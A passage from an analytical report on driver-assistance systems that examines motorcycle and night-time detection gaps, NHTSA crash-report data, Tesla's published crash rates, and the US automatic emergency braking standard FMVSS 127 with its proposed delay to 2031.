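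The evidence for gaps in the training data is indirect. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Reuters that it is extremely difficult to collect and organize data on motorcycles and bicycles across the full range of weather, roads and traffic. A motorcycle in the dark combines two less common conditions. In a made-up example where 1 percent of the vehicles in a set of driving images are motorcycles and 10 percent of the images were taken at night, only about one vehicle in a thousand would be a motorcycle at night, and fewer still if motorcyclists mostly ride by day. Tesla hasn't published the real percentages, so nobody outside the company can check whether its networks were trained on enough examples.

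Carmakers also have an incentive to tune their systems for cars and neglect motorcycles. Cicchino and Kidd (2023) point out in *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes* that most vehicles hit from behind are passenger vehicles and that most test programmes began with a target shaped like the back of a car. I find this incentive and the thin night data more persuasive than the tail-light theory, partly because other makers' cars show the same weakness on the test track, where it is clear what happened.

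### Tests with motorcycles and trailers

Kidd and researchers from Transport Canada, Canada's transport department, drove five 2021 and 2022 models from Acura, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo at a range of vehicles and dummies. All five had IIHS's top rating for front crash prevention at the time. At 31 to 44 mph, the cars sounded a collision warning in about nine out of ten trials with the standard car target, but in only about seven out of ten with the two motorcycle targets. They also gave warnings in fewer than eight out of ten trials with a school bus, a fire truck, a tractor-trailer and a box-shaped dry van trailer. Kidd thought the software had trouble with very large vehicles because of their dimensions.

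IIHS had based its top rating on a test at 12 and 25 mph with a car target. By the end of 2022 every vehicle it tested was earning that rating, so it replaced the test with a harder one at 31, 37 and 43 mph. IIHS's *FCP 2.0 test protocol* specifies three stationary targets: a dummy car, a dummy motorcycle and a real dry van trailer. The car and the motorcycle are centred in some runs and off to one side in others. IIHS tests only the warning with the trailer, and the driver steers away before impact. A warning earns points if it comes at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact, and speed reductions account for two thirds of the maximum score.

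Motorcycles make emergency braking harder even when the car detects them, because a driver can clear one by moving only about 1.3 metres sideways. With the swerve and braking assumed earlier, a car travelling faster than about 29 mph must brake while its driver could still steer around the motorcycle. For the stopped van, that speed was 36 mph. All three speeds in the new test are above 29 mph, so software that waits to see whether the driver steers will hit the motorcycle.

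The first results, for ten small SUVs, came in April 2024. Only one was rated good, and two were rated acceptable. Cycle Gear's *New testing shows car safety systems still can't see motorcycles* noted that even the one rated good did not avoid every collision with the motorcycle. The Honda CR-V, rated acceptable, stopped or nearly stopped for the motorcycle at 31 and 37 mph but did not slow consistently at 43 mph, according to Carrier Management (2024).

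Ten months later, 22 of another 30 vehicles rated good or acceptable, as IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reported. The motorcycle was the most common stumbling block for the rest:

| Rating | Vehicles | Braking for the motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 16 | Stopped in most trials, a few hit it after slowing substantially |
| Acceptable | 6 | All hit it at 43 mph, some at more than 25 mph |
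| Marginal | 1 | Not reported separately |
| Poor | 7 | All hit it at 31 mph even when it was centred |

The cars did better with the trailer. Those rated good gave a timely warning in every trial, and those rated poor did in most. These results cover warnings for the back of a trailer, so they do not show whether a car would brake for a trailer or recognize the side of one crossing its path.

The gain from three in ten vehicles to 22 in 30 is encouraging, but it overstates how much any given model improved because the vehicles were different. No Tesla was among the 30. The test also uses a stationary motorcycle and approach speeds of up to 43 mph, whereas Embry was riding on a freeway and the car behind him was doing 75 mph or more. Even so, the rating gives carmakers more reason to work on motorcycles than FMVSS 127 does, since that standard has no motorcycle test. Euro NCAP and its Australasian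 counterpart had also added motorcycle targets by 2023.

### Crashes avoided, by type of vehicle struck

Cicchino and Kidd checked whether the weakness shows up in real crashes. They examined more than 160,000 police-reported rear-end crashes in 18 states from 2017 to 2021 in which the striking vehicle was a 2016 to 2020 model. They compared vehicles that had both collision warning and AEB with vehicles that had neither. The rates below are crashes per 100,000 registered vehicle years (one vehicle registered for one year is one vehicle year).

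| Vehicle struck | Rate without the systems | Rate with them | Adjusted reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicle | 371.1 | 141.0 | 53.4% (52.6 to 54.2) |
| Medium or heavy truck | 8.7 | 4.4 | 38.4% (33.5 to 43.0) |
| Motorcycle | 1.1 | 0.5 | 41.0% (26.7 to 52.5) |

The raw motorcycle crash rate fell by about half, or 41 percent after adjusting for other differences between the vehicles. The difference in effect between motorcycles and passenger vehicles is statistically significant, though the confidence interval for motorcycles is wide because the study had only 502 motorcycle crashes. Cicchino and Kidd estimate that AEB could prevent another 500 crashes a year if it worked as well for motorcycles as it does for cars.

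For fatal and serious crashes the order reverses, with a reduction of 61.6 percent for motorcycles and 51.4 percent for passenger vehicles. However, the motorcycle figure is based on only 66 crashes, its interval runs from 34 to 78 percent, and the difference from passenger vehicles is not statistically significant.

The study also does not show how much of the weakness is due to detection. It did not separate night from day, or moving motorcycles from stopped ones, and it used registrations because it had no record of where people drove. Earlier research that Cicchino and Kidd cite found AEB less effective in the dark, so the benefit for a motorcycle at night may well be smaller than 41 percent. But the cars in the study are older than most of those in the new IIHS test, and the better systems now stop for a motorcycle that the 2018 versions might have hit.

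### How often people do the same

Drivers without any assistance hit motorcycles from behind too. From 2016 to 2019, US police recorded about 5,000 crashes a year in which a passenger vehicle rear-ended a motorcycle. According to IIHS, more than 200 motorcyclists a year die in rear impacts. Neither figure is broken down by time of day, so there is no direct human benchmark for the Riverside and Draper crashes.

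Deaths at all hours of the day allow a rough comparison. The US has about 280 million registered vehicles, so 200 deaths a year is about 0.7 per million vehicles. Tesla's December 2023 recall covered just over 2 million cars with Autopilot, which at the national rate would be involved in about 1.4 such deaths a year, or about four in three years. Futurism, citing an analysis of federal data by the website FuelArc, reported five motorcyclist deaths in three years in crashes with Teslas using driver assistance.

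The five deaths can't be compared directly with the expected four, because the four would be spread over all the driving those cars do, while the five happened with driver assistance reported as in use. If owners used it for a quarter of their miles, about one death would be expected, and five would be hard to explain by chance. If they used it for three quarters, three would be expected. The fleet was also smaller for part of that time, which lowers the expected number further. Tesla's reporting is more complete than other carmakers', so comparisons between brands are unreliable.

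The national figure includes crashes by drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones, so it would be unfair to leave the Boca Raton and Seattle crashes out of Tesla's figure. A fair test would compare deaths per mile with the system on and off, on the same kinds of road after dark.

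## What the federal crash records show (2021 to 2026)

Since 2021, companies have had to tell NHTSA about serious US crashes in which driver assistance was on. Their reports now cover thousands of crashes and show some patterns fairly clearly. But they leave out the miles driven, so they can't be used to calculate the crash rates needed to judge the motorcycle crashes fairly.

### Which crashes companies must report

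NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) applies to a list of named companies, which now includes the major carmakers, suppliers such as Bosch and Mobileye, and operators of driverless cars. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

A company must report a Level 2 crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag in any of the vehicles, or involved a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The 30-second window means companies can't leave out a crash just because the system switched off right before impact, but it also includes crashes in which the driver had taken over well before. At 71 mph, a car covers almost a kilometre in 30 seconds.

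The company must report a crash within five days of learning about it, whether from the car, a news story or a lawsuit. Before 2025, the deadline was one day. The company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late or untruthful reports.

Before the 2025 amendment, a Level 2 crash also counted if a vehicle needed towing. Now a tow-away alone counts only for systems of Level 3 and above. The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, says the amendment "significantly eases" some of the obligations. Counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not strictly comparable.

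NHTSA publishes the reports but lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. The order asks companies to keep these claims narrow. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. NHTSA still receives the full text, but the public can't tell from Tesla's reports whether Autopilot or FSD was on, or how the car behaved before the impact.

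### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA had access to the unredacted material when it investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024 (EA22-002). NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two rounds of analysis. For 446 crashes up to August 2022, investigators used onboard video, event data recorders and data logs. For another 510 over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some of the crashes.

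| Type of crash | To Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 to Aug 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver overrode Autosteer, apparently without meaning to | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta, an early version of FSD | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
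| Too little data | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows and set aside the other 489. More than half of the 467 had little to do with missing a hazard. In the second row, the car slid out of its lane while Autosteer was on. In the third, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer while the cruise control kept running. In the first round of analysis, 43 of the 55 crashes in this third group happened within five seconds of the override.

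But all 13 fatal crashes among the 467, which killed 14 people, were frontal impacts. NHTSA explains that these crashes are often severe because neither the car nor the driver reacts, so the car hits at close to full speed.

Frontal impacts fell from 57 percent of crashes of the three main types in the first round to 31 percent in the second. Tesla's software may have improved, but NHTSA also learned of the two groups of crashes in different ways. The first group includes the crashes at emergency scenes that had prompted the investigation, while the second consists of a broader range of crashes that Tesla reported under the order.

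NHTSA put every frontal impact into one category, so the table doesn't show how many involved crossing trailers, stopped vehicles, debris or motorcycles. It also provides little evidence about today's FSD, because NHTSA left the 75 FSD Beta crashes out of its analysis of crash patterns.

### How long the hazard was in view

For 109 of the 143 frontal impacts in the first round, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long before the crash an attentive driver could have seen the hazard:

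| Time in view before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Five seconds' warning is enough to stop gently from 108 km/h, so an attentive driver at that speed could have done so in 59 of the 109 crashes.

Software needs less time than a person to react. Full braking from 108 km/h has to begin about 1.7 seconds before impact, so a car that recognized the hazard as soon as a person could see it might have stopped in all but eight cases. NHTSA did not publish the speeds, and at higher speeds braking would have to begin earlier. Still, the table is strong evidence that most of these hazards appeared early enough for the car to brake. Cut-outs that leave only two or three seconds can account for only a minority of the crashes.

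Drivers rarely made up for the car's failure. In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could tell what the driver did before impact, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all.

These percentages cover only crashes, though, and a driver who brakes in time usually avoids one. The file would contain mostly inattentive drivers even if nearly everyone using Autopilot watched the road. NHTSA also had no count of the hazards that Autopilot handled correctly, so the visibility figures don't mean that it misses half of the hazards in view for five seconds.

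### What reporters found in the redacted files

In 2024, The Wall Street Journal tried to fill in the redacted fields by collecting crash reports from individual states and matching them with Tesla's federal filings. It pieced together 222 of more than 1,000 crashes, according to the transcript at VoiceTube. In 31 (14 percent), a Tesla on Autopilot failed to stop or yield for an obstacle ahead, and in 44 (20 percent) the car veered suddenly. ConsumerAffairs reported the same counts.

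The Journal's share of crashes into obstacles is lower than NHTSA's, where frontal impacts make up 22 percent of the full set of 956. The gap doesn't mean much, because the Journal could only use crashes for which it obtained state records and it defined its categories differently. Some of the cars that "veered" may belong in NHTSA's categories for lost grip or an accidental override. In both analyses, crashes into something in the car's path appear to be a large minority of the reports.

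Electrek began a similar project in 2026, limited to fatal crashes. Tesla's public reports still give the city, month, vehicle, speed before the crash, and time in UTC. For a crash in Alabama, Electrek converted 02:09 UTC to 8:09 p.m. local time, which fell within the troopers' estimate of 7:40 to 8:46 p.m. The crash was also the only fatal one involving a Tesla in the area that month. Matches like this are convincing because fatal crashes are rare. The method would work much less well for minor collisions in a large city.

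The project found crashes that hardly anyone had connected with driver assistance. In one, a motorcyclist died at a junction in Moraine, Ohio, in July 2025. Local news had called the car "a sedan", but Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* (2026) identified it as a Model X with driver assistance on.

In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes from the federal filings. They are probably these three, all of which Electrek matched:

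| Date and place | What happened | Deaths | Speed in Tesla's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May, Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida | Model 3 hit the underside of an overturned truck and a man who had stopped to help | 3 | 71 mph |
| 12 September, El Dorado Hills, California | Model Y left the road, hit a tree and caught fire | 3 | 74 mph |
| 30 September, Naples, Florida | Model X left the road, hit a traffic-light pole and rolled over | 1 | 39 mph |

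Only the first crash involved one of the hazards that driver assistance has repeatedly missed. Like the Fontana crash five years earlier, it happened before dawn, and the truck was blocking two lanes. Playtech's Romanian account, *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA*, adds that local authorities initially stressed how hard it was to see a poorly lit overturned truck.

Tesla marked the system in all three crashes as "Verified Engaged", meaning its own data confirmed the system had been on, though not necessarily at the moment of impact. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three* also notes that the 71 mph figure may be a telemetry snapshot from before the collision. The Florida Highway Patrol was still investigating the pole crash, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash*.

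The filings also contain crashes in which the Tesla was the obstacle. In October 2025, other vehicles hit two Teslas that had stopped on busy freeways in Arizona and Florida, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*. Both Tesla drivers died. Electrek suggests that phantom braking, a false alarm by the system, may have played a part. TechRadar points out that the drivers could instead have fallen ill or asleep, which would lead the system to stop the car. In that case it was working as intended, at least until it stopped in a live lane. The redacted narratives might show which explanation is right.

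### Why Tesla files most of the reports

Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of Level 2 crash reports. Lambert is very critical of Tesla's redactions but doesn't treat this share as proof that its system is worse, because Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's customers.

Tesla also learns of a larger share of its crashes. Its cars can send a signal after a serious impact, while most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to file a claim. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have 100 reportable crashes. One learns of 90 through its connected cars, and the other learns of 10 through its customers. The first files nine times as many reports, although its system is no more dangerous.

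Police records don't correct this. The Columbian's *Musk backed a boast of zero self driving Tesla crashes* quotes a California Highway Patrol spokesperson, who said officers are not experts at retrieving such data. They mostly have to take the driver's word for whether the system was on.

Even Tesla doesn't learn of every crash involving its cars. NHTSA found that the company mostly receives data when an airbag or a similar explosive-triggered device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. A damaged antenna or a lack of mobile coverage can also stop the signal. Investigators found crashes that happened with Autopilot on but that the cars had never reported to Tesla.

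Reports can also arrive late. The Interstate 75 crash in May appeared among the September filings, and NHTSA did not receive the report of a fatal November 2023 crash until June 2024. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash, so a late report isn't necessarily a violation. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla reports its crashes.

Under earlier versions of the order, some companies mislabelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or automated driving systems as Level 2. NHTSA says it is working with them to correct this.

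### The same crashes with two different mileages

Suppose that companies report 60 crashes into stopped vehicles in one year with driver assistance on. Suppose also that people driving the same motorways themselves have one such crash every 40 million miles. Whether driver assistance looks better or worse than people depends entirely on how far it drove:

| Miles with the system on | Miles per crash | Compared with people driving themselves |
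|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25 million | 60% more crashes per mile |
| 2.4 billion | 40 million | The same |
| 3 billion | 50 million | 20% fewer crashes per mile |

The real counts have the same problem. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* reports that Tesla filed 207 crashes for May 2026, compared with 157 in all of 2021. By September the monthly figure had reached 264, although the 2025 amendment had narrowed the rules. May's count is about 16 times the monthly average for 2021. If miles with driver assistance grew 20-fold in that time, the crash rate fell by about a fifth, but if they grew tenfold, it rose by more than half. The 2021 count is also probably too low, because the order only began that summer.

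Mileage alone would not show how well a car detects hazards. A car that hits one of the 1,000 stopped vehicles it meets in its lane has a far better detector than a car that hits one of 20, but each adds one crash to the records. To tell them apart, a company would have to count the stopped vehicles its cars met, including those the software missed and the driver avoided.

The public reports don't include the sensor data either, only a list of the data the company holds. For the pole crash in Naples, Tesla listed video, telematics and the event data recorder. For some crashes, the company may have little sensor data to release, because no federal rule requires a car with partial automation to record what its sensors detected. NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026), on the two fatal Ford crashes, lists this gap among its safety issues, along with carmakers' poor awareness of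 crashes involving their systems.

### Tesla's own crash rates

Tesla knows how far its cars drive with the system on, and it publishes crash rates. *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), from Teslarati, a site friendly to the company, gives recent North American figures. In these figures, a "major collision" is one that sets off an airbag.

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
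|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 5.1 to 5.7 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features such as AEB | 2.1 million |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 699,000 |

Tesla prefers to compare the first row with the last, which makes FSD look at least seven times safer. Critics object that the US average mixes different crash definitions and different kinds of driving. It also includes many older cars without AEB. Manually driven Teslas go three times as far between major collisions as the US average, so much of the sevenfold advantage doesn't come from FSD.

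The comparison with manually driven Teslas is better, and it reduces the advantage to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. But drivers choose when to switch the system on. In the following invented example, the system is 20 percent worse than people on both kinds of road and still comes out twice as safe overall:

| | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles, motorways | Crashes per million miles, other roads | Crashes per million miles, all roads |
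|---|---|---|---|---|
| People driving | 30% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| System on | 90% | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.39 |

The system's overall crash rate is low because it drives mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. This effect is probably weaker for FSD than for Autopilot, since FSD attempts whole trips. But weather, darkness and the driver's age can distort a comparison in the same way. According to Artvoice, nobody outside Tesla can audit the mileage either.

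Tesla also reports 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving in five European countries, over more than 100 million kilometres (about 62 million miles). If European rates were like the American ones, manually driven Teslas would have had about 30 major collisions over that distance, and Teslas using FSD about seven. A ratio based on seven crashes could change a lot with another year of data.

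The best independent studies of crash rates, by PARTS and by Cicchino and Kidd, measured the effect of AEB. They can't show whether a driver had switched on Level 2 before a crash, so they don't settle how crash rates compare with Level 2 on and off. The federal order doesn't help with this comparison either, because it doesn't collect reports of crashes in which the system was off.

It is also hard to judge from any of these rates what the car can detect, because FSD drives under supervision and its crash rate depends on both the software and the person watching it. If FSD fails to notice a stopped van and the driver brakes in time, Tesla still counts those miles as driven without a major collision, just as it would if the car had stopped by itself.

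## Emergency braking at highway speed and the US mandate (2024 to 2026)

In a track test, the driver can leave the brake pedal alone, which makes it clear whether the car prevented a collision by itself. FMVSS 127, the federal standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), relies on such tests. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Carmakers challenged it in court, and in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 2031.

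Congress had ordered the standard in the 2021 infrastructure law. NHTSA argued that the carmakers' 2016 pledge and its own consumer ratings, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), were not enough. The pledge covered speeds only up to 25 mph, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above that. About 65 percent of new vehicles met NCAP's tests for braking behind another vehicle. NHTSA expected the ratings alone to leave gaps, because electronic stability control and rear-visibility technology had reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while they were part of NCAP.

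### What a car has to do

The standard applies to cars, SUVs, vans, pickups and small buses with a loaded weight of up to 10,000 pounds. Their emergency braking must work from just above 6 mph up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead, and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The 2023 proposal had set no upper limit. Within those ranges, the system must warn the driver with a sound and a visual signal, and brake by itself if a collision is imminent. It must also alert the driver when a fault keeps it from performing as required.

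| Track test | Highest speed | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | 50 mph (80 km/h) | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead, driver brakes too weakly | 62 mph (100 km/h) | No contact |
| Pedestrian, in daylight and in the dark | Below 45 mph | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 50 mph | No hard braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 50 mph | No hard braking |

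Summaries of the standard usually give only the 62 mph figure, but in that test the driver brakes too.

At 50 mph the car must brake without the driver's help. As the braking formulas showed, full braking from that speed has to start while the driver could still steer around the target, so carmakers can't meet this part of the standard with a system that brakes only once steering can no longer prevent a crash.

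The 62 mph test is easier in one respect, because a driver who is already braking has probably seen the hazard and is unlikely to object to extra braking. But the car has to recognize the target from farther away. If the driver reacts one second after the warning, the car covers 28 metres in that second and needs another 43 to stop with full braking. Unless AEB brakes before the driver does, the warning has to come at least 2.5 seconds before the car would hit the target, when the target is 71 metres away.

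Even a light touch counts as a failure, which makes the tests stricter than the speeds alone would make them. A car that avoids the target in 98 of 100 runs has a 55 percent chance (0.98³⁰) of completing 30 runs without touching it. For a 97 percent chance, it could fail only about once in a thousand runs. IIHS's ratings are more forgiving because a car also earns points for slowing down before it hits the target.

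### Two tests for false braking

One test uses a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches. A radar that cannot measure height may mistake such a plate, or a manhole cover, for a stopped vehicle. In the other test, the car drives between two parked cars, and its software must determine that neither is in its path. In either test, AEB may add no more than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared).

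The gap between the parked cars is about 4.5 metres wide. The 4-degree radar beam from the earlier examples hits both of them until the approaching car is about 64 metres away. But full braking from 50 mph takes only 27 metres, and at that distance the beam is less than 2 metres wide and fits between them. Even a coarse radar could pass the test if its software delays the decision to brake until the car is closer.

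The tests also leave out the triggers that drivers describe most clearly in their complaints, such as shadows under an overpass and guardrails on curves. A camera-only system that brakes for shadows could pass both tests.

A few runs on a track also can't show how often a car will brake falsely on the road. If a car drives n miles without braking falsely, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in n miles. To show that a car brakes falsely less than once in 10,000 miles, the tester would have to drive it about 30,000 miles without any false braking.

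NHTSA considered two alternatives to these tests, requiring carmakers to document how they prevent false braking and requiring cars to store data. Stored data on AEB activations might have provided a count of false brakings per mile, which the crash studies lack. The final standard kept the track tests.

### Which of these failures the tests cover

According to National Law Review, the standard defines a "lead vehicle" as a test vehicle ahead of the car in the same lane and facing the same way. This definition excludes several of the vehicles that driver assistance has hit.

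| Hazard | Covered by the tests? |
|---|---|
| Car stopped in the lane, in daylight | Yes, up to 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver also brakes |
| The same car, approached at 75 mph | AEB has to operate, but no test checks how well |
| The same car at night | No, only the pedestrian tests include darkness |
| Fire engine parked diagonally across the lane | No |
| Stopped car revealed by a cut-out | No |
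| Trailer crossing the road | No |
| Motorcycle | No |
| Overturned truck or debris | No |

The two Fords that hit stopped cars in 2024 were travelling at 72 and 75 mph in the dark, conditions that fall within the gaps in the second and third rows. FMVSS 127 would have required their emergency braking to operate at those speeds, but its tests would not have shown whether the system could recognize a stopped car early enough to help.

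Many fatal rear-end crashes fall within these gaps. By NHTSA's figures, about 40 percent happen on roads with speed limits above 60 mph, and nearly half happen outside daylight, when the standard has no test with a vehicle as the target. For injury crashes, the shares are 27 and 26 percent, so the tests represent injury crashes much better than fatal ones.

Sensors improved to pass the tests at 50 and 62 mph will probably also detect some stopped vehicles better at night or at higher speeds. It is less certain how much they will help with other shapes. In IIHS's experiments, five highly rated models warned of a motorcycle less reliably than of a car. A crossing trailer resembles the test target even less, because the camera has to recognize it from the side.

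The standard also does not regulate cruise control. A carmaker could pass every test and still sell adaptive cruise control that does not respond to stationary vehicles above a certain speed, as Ford does. The car would then approach a stopped van without slowing and depend entirely on AEB to brake.

### What NHTSA expects it to save

In 2019, according to NHTSA, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000 in the US. Motor vehicles of all kinds killed 6,272 pedestrians, 65 percent of whom were struck by the front of a light vehicle. NHTSA estimates that its emergency braking standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

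The estimated number of lives saved is about 6 percent of those rear-end and frontal pedestrian deaths combined. That is modest for a technology that halves rear-end crashes, presumably because most new cars would have some form of AEB without the standard, and the estimate counts only the improvement over those systems.

The regulator estimated the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit at $5.82 to 7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report. Americans buy roughly 15 million new light vehicles a year, so the cost is about $24 per vehicle. If the benefit also refers to one year's new vehicles, as is usual in such estimates, the cost would have to reach about $400 per vehicle to cancel out the lower estimate of the net benefit.

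The margin is wide enough that carmakers could add a better radar to every car and the benefits would probably still exceed the costs, even if NHTSA had badly underestimated the equipment's price.

False braking could erase the net benefit much faster. The lower estimate of that benefit is about $390 per vehicle. If the standard causes one extra false braking every 10,000 miles and a car lasts 150,000 miles, the owner experiences 15 of them, and an average harm of $26 each would cancel the benefit. One crash costing $26,000 per thousand false brakings would be enough, without counting the annoyance. Nobody has published the actual rate or harm of false braking, but the dispute over the standard depends on them far more than on the price of a radar.

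### The carmakers' case

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a trade group whose members include GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai, petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. According to Boursorama, the group says the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology, and that it is unrealistic to expect cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.

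NHTSA had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 from its own tests. Many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided hitting both the vehicle ahead and the pedestrian dummy, even at higher speeds than the agency's existing test procedures required. NHTSA took this as evidence that carmakers could meet tougher requirements.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because those existing procedures used low speeds, and a car can exceed their requirements and still fail at 50 mph. In AAA's 2022 tests, each of the four popular models tested hit a stationary car at least once at 40 mph, so none would have met a no-contact rule even at that speed.

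Carmakers could still meet the 2029 deadline despite the 2022 failures. The better results in IIHS's harder rating suggest that they improve braking fairly quickly when a test gives them a reason to. But going from that test's top speed of 43 mph to 50 mph adds about a third to the stopping distance, and a car that nearly stops before hitting the obstacle still fails FMVSS 127.

The carmakers' other main argument is that the standard would have side effects. In November 2026 Bozzella said that without substantial changes, it would make cars with AEB behave unpredictably and erratically, which would frustrate and confuse drivers. He added that some carmakers might stop selling certain models. A car that brakes hard for no reason may also be hit from behind.

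He has a point about the 50 mph test, since a car can pass it only by braking while its driver still has room to steer. The risk of being hit from behind is harder to judge. The PARTS studies found no clear increase in such crashes, but carmakers had not tuned the systems studied to avoid all contact at 50 mph, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that FMVSS 127 would require.

The NTSB wanted the tests to cover more than a compact car. That would give carmakers more ways to fail and more reason to make AEB brake early. Consumer Reports asked for fewer false alarms, and earlier braking would make that harder to achieve.

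### Europe and China

US carmakers have pointed to the European standard as a better model. UN Regulation 152, which all new cars in the EU have had to meet since July 2024, asks for less at high speed:

| Braking for a stationary car, without help from the driver | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest test speed | 80 km/h (50 mph) | 60 km/h (37 mph) |
| Highest speed at which the car must avoid all contact | 80 km/h (50 mph) | About 40 km/h (25 mph) |
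| Impact speed allowed at 60 km/h | None | 35 km/h (22 mph) |

The important difference is the highest speed at which the car must avoid all contact. Above 58 km/h on a dry road, a car can avoid a collision by braking only if it starts while the driver could still steer around the obstacle. Regulation 152 requires complete avoidance only at speeds well below that, and at 60 km/h it allows a collision. A carmaker can therefore meet it with software that waits to brake until the driver can no longer steer clear, which keeps false alarms down.

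It also does not test braking for a stopped vehicle on a motorway. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it would need at 108 km/h. Regulation 152 does cover pedestrians, and its newer versions also cover cyclists, whom FMVSS 127 leaves out.

In September 2025, about six months after the fatal Xiaomi crash in Anhui, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems. A standard for the whole system can require the cruise control to slow down for a stationary vehicle long before emergency braking becomes necessary, whereas FMVSS 127 tests only the last seconds before a collision.

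### From the first petitions to the proposed delay

In June 2024 the trade group and several manufacturers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the standard. NHTSA granted parts of the petitions in November 2024 but left the main requirements in place, and the group went to court on 17 January 2025.

Three days later, the incoming Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA (2025) moved the effective date of its November amendments to 20 March 2025. In February, the Department of Transportation asked the court to pause the case while the department reviewed the standard. The carmakers did not object, and the court agreed. In March 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the department told the court that it was preparing to propose giving carmakers two more years to meet the "challenging aspects of the standard".

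The proposal followed on 24 November 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as final, but its text describes a notice of proposed rulemaking. Major carmakers would have until 1 September 2031 to comply instead of 2029, and small manufacturers until 2032 instead of 2030. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may deviate from their targets and add a procedure for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions.

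NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison justified the delay by saying that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". The evidence comes from preliminary NCAP tests on 2025 models. According to the announcement, current systems "face challenges in consistently avoiding contact in high-speed and low-light scenarios".

That sentence could describe a car that stops in 19 of 20 runs and brushes the target in the other, or one that hits it at 30 mph every time. The announcement does not give the number of cars, the speeds or the failure rates, or say whether the low-light failures involved pedestrians or vehicles. Pedestrians seem more likely, since FMVSS 127 uses only pedestrian targets in the dark.

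Tests of 2025 models are also weak evidence of what carmakers can do by 2029. Carmakers had probably chosen most of the sensors for those cars before NHTSA issued the standard. They then had little reason to hurry, because the deadline was years away, a lawsuit was on hold and the administration was reviewing the rule. The results may reflect limited effort so far rather than an inability to meet the standard.

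NHTSA's practical argument is stronger. US carmakers certify their own vehicles and may not sell a model they cannot certify. In the notice, which Land Line quotes, the agency says there is "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" and that carmakers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale. A company planning a 2029 model has to choose its radar and cameras well before then. If the software later fails one test in a hundred, the company can't easily add a sensor that late.

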